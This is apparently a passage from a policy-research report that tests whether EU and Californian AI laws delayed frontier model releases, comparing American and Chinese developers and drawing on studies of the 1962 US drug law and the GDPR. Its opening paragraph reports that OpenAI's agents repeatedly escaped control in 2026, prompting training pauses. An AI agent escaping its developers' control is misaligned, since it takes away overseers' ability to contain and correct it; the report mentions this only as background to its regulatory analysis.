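The incidents of 2026 are a simpler explanation for most of the known pauses. OpenAI stopped training after its agents had repeatedly escaped control, which gave it strong practical reasons to stop even without a legal duty. The framework could still have affected how long OpenAI waited or which safeguards it added.

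The government's request about GPT-5.6 was only partly voluntary. OpenAI had no known legal duty to restrict the model, but two weeks earlier it had seen the government shut down a competitor's best product after that competitor resisted a request. Under GovAI's method, this case would need a primary cause, which could defensibly be classified as regulatory or non-regulatory. It would be regulatory if the threat of an order mattered most, and non-regulatory if OpenAI mainly wanted to stay on good terms with the government.

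## Can a comparison group isolate the effect of the laws?

Studying individual delays misses the ones that nobody announced. Economists often address this kind of problem by using a group that a law doesn't cover to estimate what the covered group would have done without the law. For frontier AI, no group is both outside the laws and similar enough to the developers they cover. Chinese developers are the obvious candidates, but comparing them with the five American developers gives an unreliable estimate. The comparison suggests that the laws halved American releases, and small changes to it make that result disappear.

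### How the method works

The method is called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in the group the law covers with the change over the same months in a group it doesn't cover. With counts, the comparison is usually a ratio:

effect = (covered after ÷ covered before) ÷ (uncovered after ÷ uncovered before).

In an invented example, covered developers go from 20 releases to 24, while uncovered developers go from 10 to 15, an increase of half. At the same growth rate, covered developers should reach 30 releases without the law. They make 24, so the estimated effect is a ratio of 0.8, or a fifth fewer releases.

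The analyst doesn't have to measure the other causes with this method. For example, a new training method that raises everyone's releases by 30% raises both ratios equally and cancels out. The analyst does have to assume parallel trends, meaning that without the law both groups' releases would have changed in the same proportion. Nobody can check this for the months after the law, but it is hard to believe if the two groups changed in different proportions in earlier years. The method also requires that the law not affect the uncovered group.

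### American and Chinese developers

We counted release events in Epoch AI's table for the years before and after 2 August 2025, when the EU duties began.

| Developer | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 5 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 4 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 5 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 5 |
| MiniMax | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese total | 10 | 26 |
| Five American developers | 31 | 36 |

American releases grew by a factor of 1.16 and Chinese releases by a factor of 2.6, so the effect is 1.16 ÷ 2.6, or 0.45. Taken at face value, this means that without the laws the five American developers would have made 81 releases, an average of one every 23 days for each developer, and that the laws prevented 45 of them.

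The result is also imprecise. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/36 + 1/31 + 1/26 + 1/10) = 0.446, which gives a 95% interval from 0.19 to 1.07. A comparison group adds two more small counts to the calculation, and the 10 Chinese releases in the first year account for half of the variance.

The estimated shortfall also depends on whether we assume that the American developers would have added the same number of releases as the Chinese developers or grown in the same proportion. If they had added the same number, they would have reached 31 + 16 = 47 releases, and the shortfall is 23%. If they had grown in the same proportion, it is 55%. A group that starts with 10 releases can double much more easily than one that starts with 31.

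The previous year can be used to test for parallel trends, because neither law's duties applied to these models then. From the year ending 1 August 2024 to the following year, American releases rose from 17 to 31 while Chinese releases fell from 13 to 10. The same formula gives an "effect" of 2.4 for a date on which no duty began. The two groups' trends were therefore already diverging before the duties applied, in the opposite direction to the later change.

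If we use the year to August 2024 as the baseline for both groups, the apparent halving disappears. American releases went from 17 to 36 over the two years and Chinese releases from 13 to 26, so both roughly doubled. The table lists no organisation for four of the 13 early Chinese releases, so we assigned them by model name. Leaving them out lowers the ratio of the American growth factor to the Chinese one from 1.06 to 0.73.

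### Why the Chinese count rose so fast

Half of the 16 additional Chinese releases came from Z.ai and MiniMax, which had none in the table the year before. Releases from the three Chinese developers present in both years rose from 10 to 18. With only those three included, the effect becomes 0.65.

Some of the new entrants may have released models before they first appeared in the table. The first models listed under Z.ai and MiniMax are GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2.5, and those version numbers suggest earlier models that Epoch never scored. Coverage also ended for some developers. Baichuan and 01.AI, two Chinese developers with several models in 2023, have no rows after March 2024. If Epoch became more interested in Chinese models as they approached the frontier, the number of Chinese models in the table would rise even if the developers released them at a constant pace.

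Many of the added models were also small. One way to compare similar models is to keep only releases within ten ECI points of the best score at the time, for both countries. This table shows how each choice changes the result.

| Comparison group | Comparison releases | American releases | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese developers | 10 → 26 | 31 → 36 | 0.45 | 0.19–1.07 |
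| Chinese developers present in both years | 10 → 18 | 31 → 36 | 0.65 | 0.26–1.60 |
| All Chinese developers, models near the frontier | 9 → 15 | 27 → 33 | 0.73 | 0.28–1.94 |
| Present in both years, models near the frontier | 9 → 12 | 27 → 33 | 0.92 | 0.34–2.50 |
| All Chinese developers, baseline one year earlier | 13 → 26 | 17 → 36 | 1.06 | 0.44–2.55 |
| All other developers in the table | 7 → 3 | 31 → 36 | 2.71 | 0.65–11.4 |

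All of these choices are defensible, and the estimated effect of the laws ranges from halving releases to nearly tripling them. Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect.

Chinese and American developers also buy chips under different conditions. The chip maker Nvidia's forecast for the quarter after 25 October 2026 includes no sales of data-centre computing to China, according to the Japanese newsletter FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). The forecast covers a later period than those compared here, but it shows that the two groups don't share the same supply. If a lack of chips held back Chinese releases, they would have risen even faster with equal access, and the calculated effect would be further below 1.

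Chinese developers that offer their models to European customers create the opposite bias, because they have to follow the EU law too. If the law reduced releases by 20% in both groups, the estimated ratio would be 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, and the law would appear to have had no effect. We can't correct for this without knowing which models Chinese developers offered in the EU and how fully they complied.

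### Developers below the thresholds

Both laws put their heaviest duties on the largest models, so smaller developers could serve as a comparison group. The comparison would be imperfect for the EU law, which still places lighter duties on models below its threshold.

The other developers make a poor comparison group. Of their seven releases in the earlier year, four came from Mistral, a French company that has to comply with the EU law in its home market, and two came from Amazon and Microsoft, which are large companies. Of the three releases in the later year, one came from Mistral, one from Nvidia and one from Thinking Machines. One more or one fewer release by any of these companies would have changed the result considerably.

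Models between the EU and California thresholds offer a better comparison group in principle. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine sets of rules, finds that the EU covers more models than any of the American state laws. A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations falls into the EU's heavier tier but not under SB 53. The EU duties applied to such models both before and after January 2026, so comparing these models with larger ones across that date could isolate the effect of California's law. But developers rarely publish training compute, and the same teams often work on both sizes, so work on a large model's SB 53 report might also delay a smaller model.

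### One release for the whole world

Comparing markets instead of developers avoids many of these problems. For each model, a researcher subtracts the American release date from the European one, which cancels out anything that delayed the model everywhere, such as a chip shortage or a failed training run. GovAI's study used this approach and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a release.

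Unfortunately, the comparison also cancels out any delay that the law causes everywhere. Suppose a model is ready on day *R*, and European duties add *e* days while American duties add *a* days. With separate launches, Europeans get the model on day *R* + *e* and Americans on day *R* + *a*, so the gap is *e* − *a*. With a single worldwide launch, everyone gets it on day *R* plus the larger of *e* and *a*, so the gap is zero.

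Suppose the European paperwork takes 14 days and the American paperwork takes none. If the developer launches separately in each market, a researcher can measthe 14-day gap. But if the developer prefers to announce and launch everywhere on the same day, Americans also wait 14 days, leaving no gap to measure.

California's law has no comparison market inside the United States. Developers generally launch nationally, so customers in Texas get the same model on the same day as customers in California.

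### Models that developers keep for themselves

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer makes a model available to outsiders, so models used only inside a company might serve as a comparison group. If developers kept producing internal models at the same pace but released public ones more slowly, the law would be a plausible cause of the slowdown.

But a law can move models from one group to the other. Suppose a developer finishes ten models a year and releases eight. If the law leads it to release only six, the public count falls by a quarter and the internal-only count doubles from two to four. The formula would give 0.75 ÷ 2, or 0.375, which greatly exaggerates the fall. The law also partly covers internal models, since large developers must report on the catastrophic risks of using them. Outsiders can't make the comparison anyway, because developers don't publish the dates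 on which their staff started using each model.

### The 1962 drug law

Researchers have faced similar problems with other laws, and American drug regulation is a classic case. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe, Congress began requiring proof that a new drug was effective, not just safe. It also removed the deadline by which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to object to a drug. These changes governed whether a drug could be sold, so the size of their effect is a poor guide to what a disclosure duty would do, but the methods used to study them are more useful here.

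Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody had previously sold. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted this model to the 15 years from 1948 to 1962:

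new drugs in a year = constant + b × log(prescriptions) + c × log(spending on doctors) − 0.67 × drugs already developed.

The prescription and spending figures are averages centred two years earlier, because developing a drug took about that long. In the model, the number of drugs companies want on the market depends on the market's size, and each year they close about two thirds of the gap between that number and the actual one. For the years after 1962, the model predicted 41 new drugs a year. The actual number was about 25 lower, and Peltzman attributed the entire fall since 1962 to the law.

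One objection is that the number of new drugs was already falling, from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman answered that his model accounts for nearly all of that earlier fall and predicts a recovery that did not happen. But the model was fitted to 15 observations and includes only demand. If companies were running out of promising compounds to test, its estimate of the law's effect would have included the resulting decline.

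### Britain as a comparison group

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas made this criticism in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). They listed four other possible explanations for the fall in new drugs. The fall might have been limited to unimportant drugs, or researchers might have used up the best opportunities. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious regardless of the law, and advances in safety science might have led companies to run more expensive tests.

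Most of these causes should have affected Britain too. Britain had a strong drug industry and similar medical standards, but until 1971 it didn't require formal proof that a drug worked. Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared research productivity in the two countries. They measured it as the number of new drugs per million dollars spent on research about five years earlier.

| Period | United States | United Kingdom |
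|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The difference-in-differences calculation gives (0.039 ÷ 0.232) ÷ (0.144 ÷ 0.408), or 0.48, so the law roughly halved productivity. In their fuller analysis, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the law raised the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. Britain's decline suggests that Peltzman was wrong to attribute the whole US decline to the law.

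This comparison group had flaws too. British companies sold drugs in the United States, so the American law could discourage them from developing a drug at all. Grabowski and colleagues accepted this flaw because it would make the law's estimated effect too small rather than too large. American companies also supplied many of Britain's new drugs, so fewer American discoveries meant fewer British launches. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only drugs discovered in each country's own laboratories. Britain had also introduced safety reviews in 1963, and the British data included only two years from before the American law.

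Peltzman made a simpler comparison with Britain as a check. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, so the ratio fell to 0.46 of its earlier value. The equivalent figure for American and Chinese AI releases is 0.45, but the drug result has much better support. The number of new drugs in the United States fell sharply, whereas the number of American AI releases rose. British drug companies in 1962 also resembled American ones much more closely than the Chinese AI developers, which include two new entrants, resemble OpenAI and Google.

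### The GDPR and Google's app store

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is a closer legal parallel. Developers don't need approval to release an app, but they must spend money on compliance or face fines. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019, before and after the law took effect in May 2018.

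About a third of the available apps disappeared around that time. The number leaving the store rose from roughly 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 in the quarter after the law took effect. The number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

Janßen and colleagues looked for a comparison group but concluded that the world "lacks untreated regions". In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store. For developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. A difference-in-differences analysis would therefore have shown little or no effect, even though this was the largest wave of departures in the data. Janßen and colleagues instead interpret the departures outside Europe as a sign that the law had worldwide effects.

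That interpretation needs other evidence, since something unrelated to the law could also have caused apps to leave everywhere. The study's best evidence compares apps that the law affected to different degrees. Among apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location or contacts, 29.7% left within a quarter of the law taking effect, compared with 15.6% of other apps. The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, so a change at Google alone can't explain the decline.

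Google's clean-up of its store is a more serious rival explanation for the departures. In 2017, Google removed more than 700,000 apps for breaking its rules. Janßen and colleagues argue that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the spike. Critics reply that nobody can separate the effect of Google's enforcement from that of the law without its removal records. Comparing apps with and without sensitive permissions doesn't settle the dispute, because apps that violated users' privacy were also more likely to break Google's rules. The number of new apps also began to fall in the second half of 2017, before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, as Janßen and colleagues suggest, but the timing is also consistent with another cause.

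### What these researchers had that release counts lack

Studies in both literatures had far more events to count. Peltzman's averages imply about 630 new drugs over 20 years, compared with 67 release events by the five American AI developers over two years. Even a perfect comparison group wouldn't make up for such small numbers. A difference-in-differences study would need about 670 releases in each group before the law to detect a 20% fall with 80% power, and about 80 to detect a halving.

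Grabowski and colleagues also knew how much companies spent on research, so they could measure output relative to spending. The nearest equivalent for AI would be releases per dollar of research computing. OpenAI made about 1.8 releases per billion dollars in the year before August 2025 and 1.2 in the year after, based on its estimated spending on research computing in 2024 and 2025 respectively. The periods don't match exactly, and the fall could just mean that newer models cost more to develop. A comparison group would help rule that out, but it would need spending figures too.

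The app study measured how strongly the law affected each product. It also included a survey of 650 German app developers, in which one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch a finished one. Release data cannot show products that were finished but never launched. A similar survey of staff at AI developers would be cheap, although people who dislike a law may exaggerate how much it harmed them.

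One technique from the study by Janßen and colleagues would work on Epoch's table now. They found only 44% of apps in the quarter the apps launched, so their counts for recent quarters were always too low. They corrected for this by comparing apps found within the same number of quarters after launch. Anyone with archived editions of Epoch's table could do the same by counting only models that appeared in it within, say, three months of release.

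### Later laws as further tests

New laws will take effect at different times over the next few years, but the staggered dates won't provide a comparison group for AI releases. Many studies compare states that adopt a law early with states that adopt it later. New York can't serve as a comparison for California when both get the same model on the same day. Each new law just adds another before-and-after comparison of the same few companies.

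New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027, and the state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce it, according to FORSMILE. CSIS describes its requirements as similar to those of California's SB 53. RAISE requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, but this applies only after something has gone wrong. A company that already complies with SB 53 will have little more to do before a launch. Finding no change in releases in early 2027 would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether SB 53 had slowed them.

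The end of the EU grace period on 2 August 2027 is more promising, although it would test the effect on withdrawals, not releases. If bringing the older models into compliance is expensive, developers would probably retire many of them just before the deadline, as app developers seem to have done in 2018. Models launched shortly after 2 August 2025 would be a good comparison group because they are almost the same age but face no new duty in 2027. But the five American developers made only sixteen releases in the six months around 2 August 2025, and many of those models may be withdrawn by 2027 for reasons unrelated to the law.

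Illinois could provide the most informative test. CSIS reports that the state's SB 315 requires outside evaluation, which California and New York leave optional, and that the audits begin in 2028. These audits could delay releases because developers have less control over an outside auditor's schedule than over their own staff's. They may also have to wait if several of them need the same few auditors. Any delay would depend on whether an audit has to finish before a launch or can follow a yearly schedule.

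The Illinois audits should be hardest on developers that had rarely used outside evaluators before. Researchers can identify these developers in advance because SB 53 requires large developers to describe the role of third-party evaluators in their transparency reports. If these developers' launches slowed in 2028 but launches by developers with established evaluators did not, that would be better evidence of the audits' effect than any comparison now available.

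A repeal would also help isolate the effect of the laws. CSIS describes the Trump administration's efforts to have a federal law override state AI laws. If Congress passed such a law, any delay caused by SB 53 should shrink. Drug regulation offers an example of testing what happens when rules are loosened. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later paper, reports that more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell after the United States made it easier to sell generic drugs in 2017.

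### The records that would allow a real test

Dated internal launch schedules would be far more useful than additional release counts. A developer planning a launch sets target dates for training, safety tests, documentation, legal review and the launch itself. A researcher with both the target dates and the actual dates could measure each model's delay in days.

Delays measured in days provide much more information than counts. Suppose the gap between planned and actual launch dates has a standard deviation of 20 days. Detecting an additional delay of 15 days with 80% power would take about 28 launches before the law and 28 after. The five American developers made more than 28 launches in each year.

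The planned launch date isn't enough on its own, because a developer that expects two weeks of extra paperwork will include them in the plan. Then the launch is on time and the law still delayed it. To avoid this problem, researchers would need the date on which each task finished. For one model, the delay caused by a legal duty is

launch date − the date on which everything else was ready,

or zero if the legal work finished first. Suppose safety tests end on day 40, the servers are ready on day 45 and lawyers approve the transparency report on day 52. The report delayed the launch by seven days.

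This calculation needs no comparison group, but it does need records from before the law. Developers were already writing system cards in 2024, and if those also took until day 52, the legal duty added nothing. Researchers would need the following records for each model, from at least a year before August 2025:

- the date training ended and the date staff began using the model;
- each version of the launch schedule, with the reason for every change;
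- the start and end dates of safety tests, documentation and legal review;
- the dates on which customers in each market gained and lost access;
- the amount of computing used in training;
- the same information for models that the developer cancelled.

Developers have most of this information but little reason to publish it, since publishing it would reveal their plans to competitors. An independent researcher could examine the records under a confidentiality agreement and publish only averages. The EU's AI Office already has part of the record, because companies must notify it of their most capable models and send it their risk reports. It could publish how many days usually pass between notification and launch. Those figures would show whether the process slowed as enforcement began, but not how long the same steps took before the law, because they would start only in August 2025.
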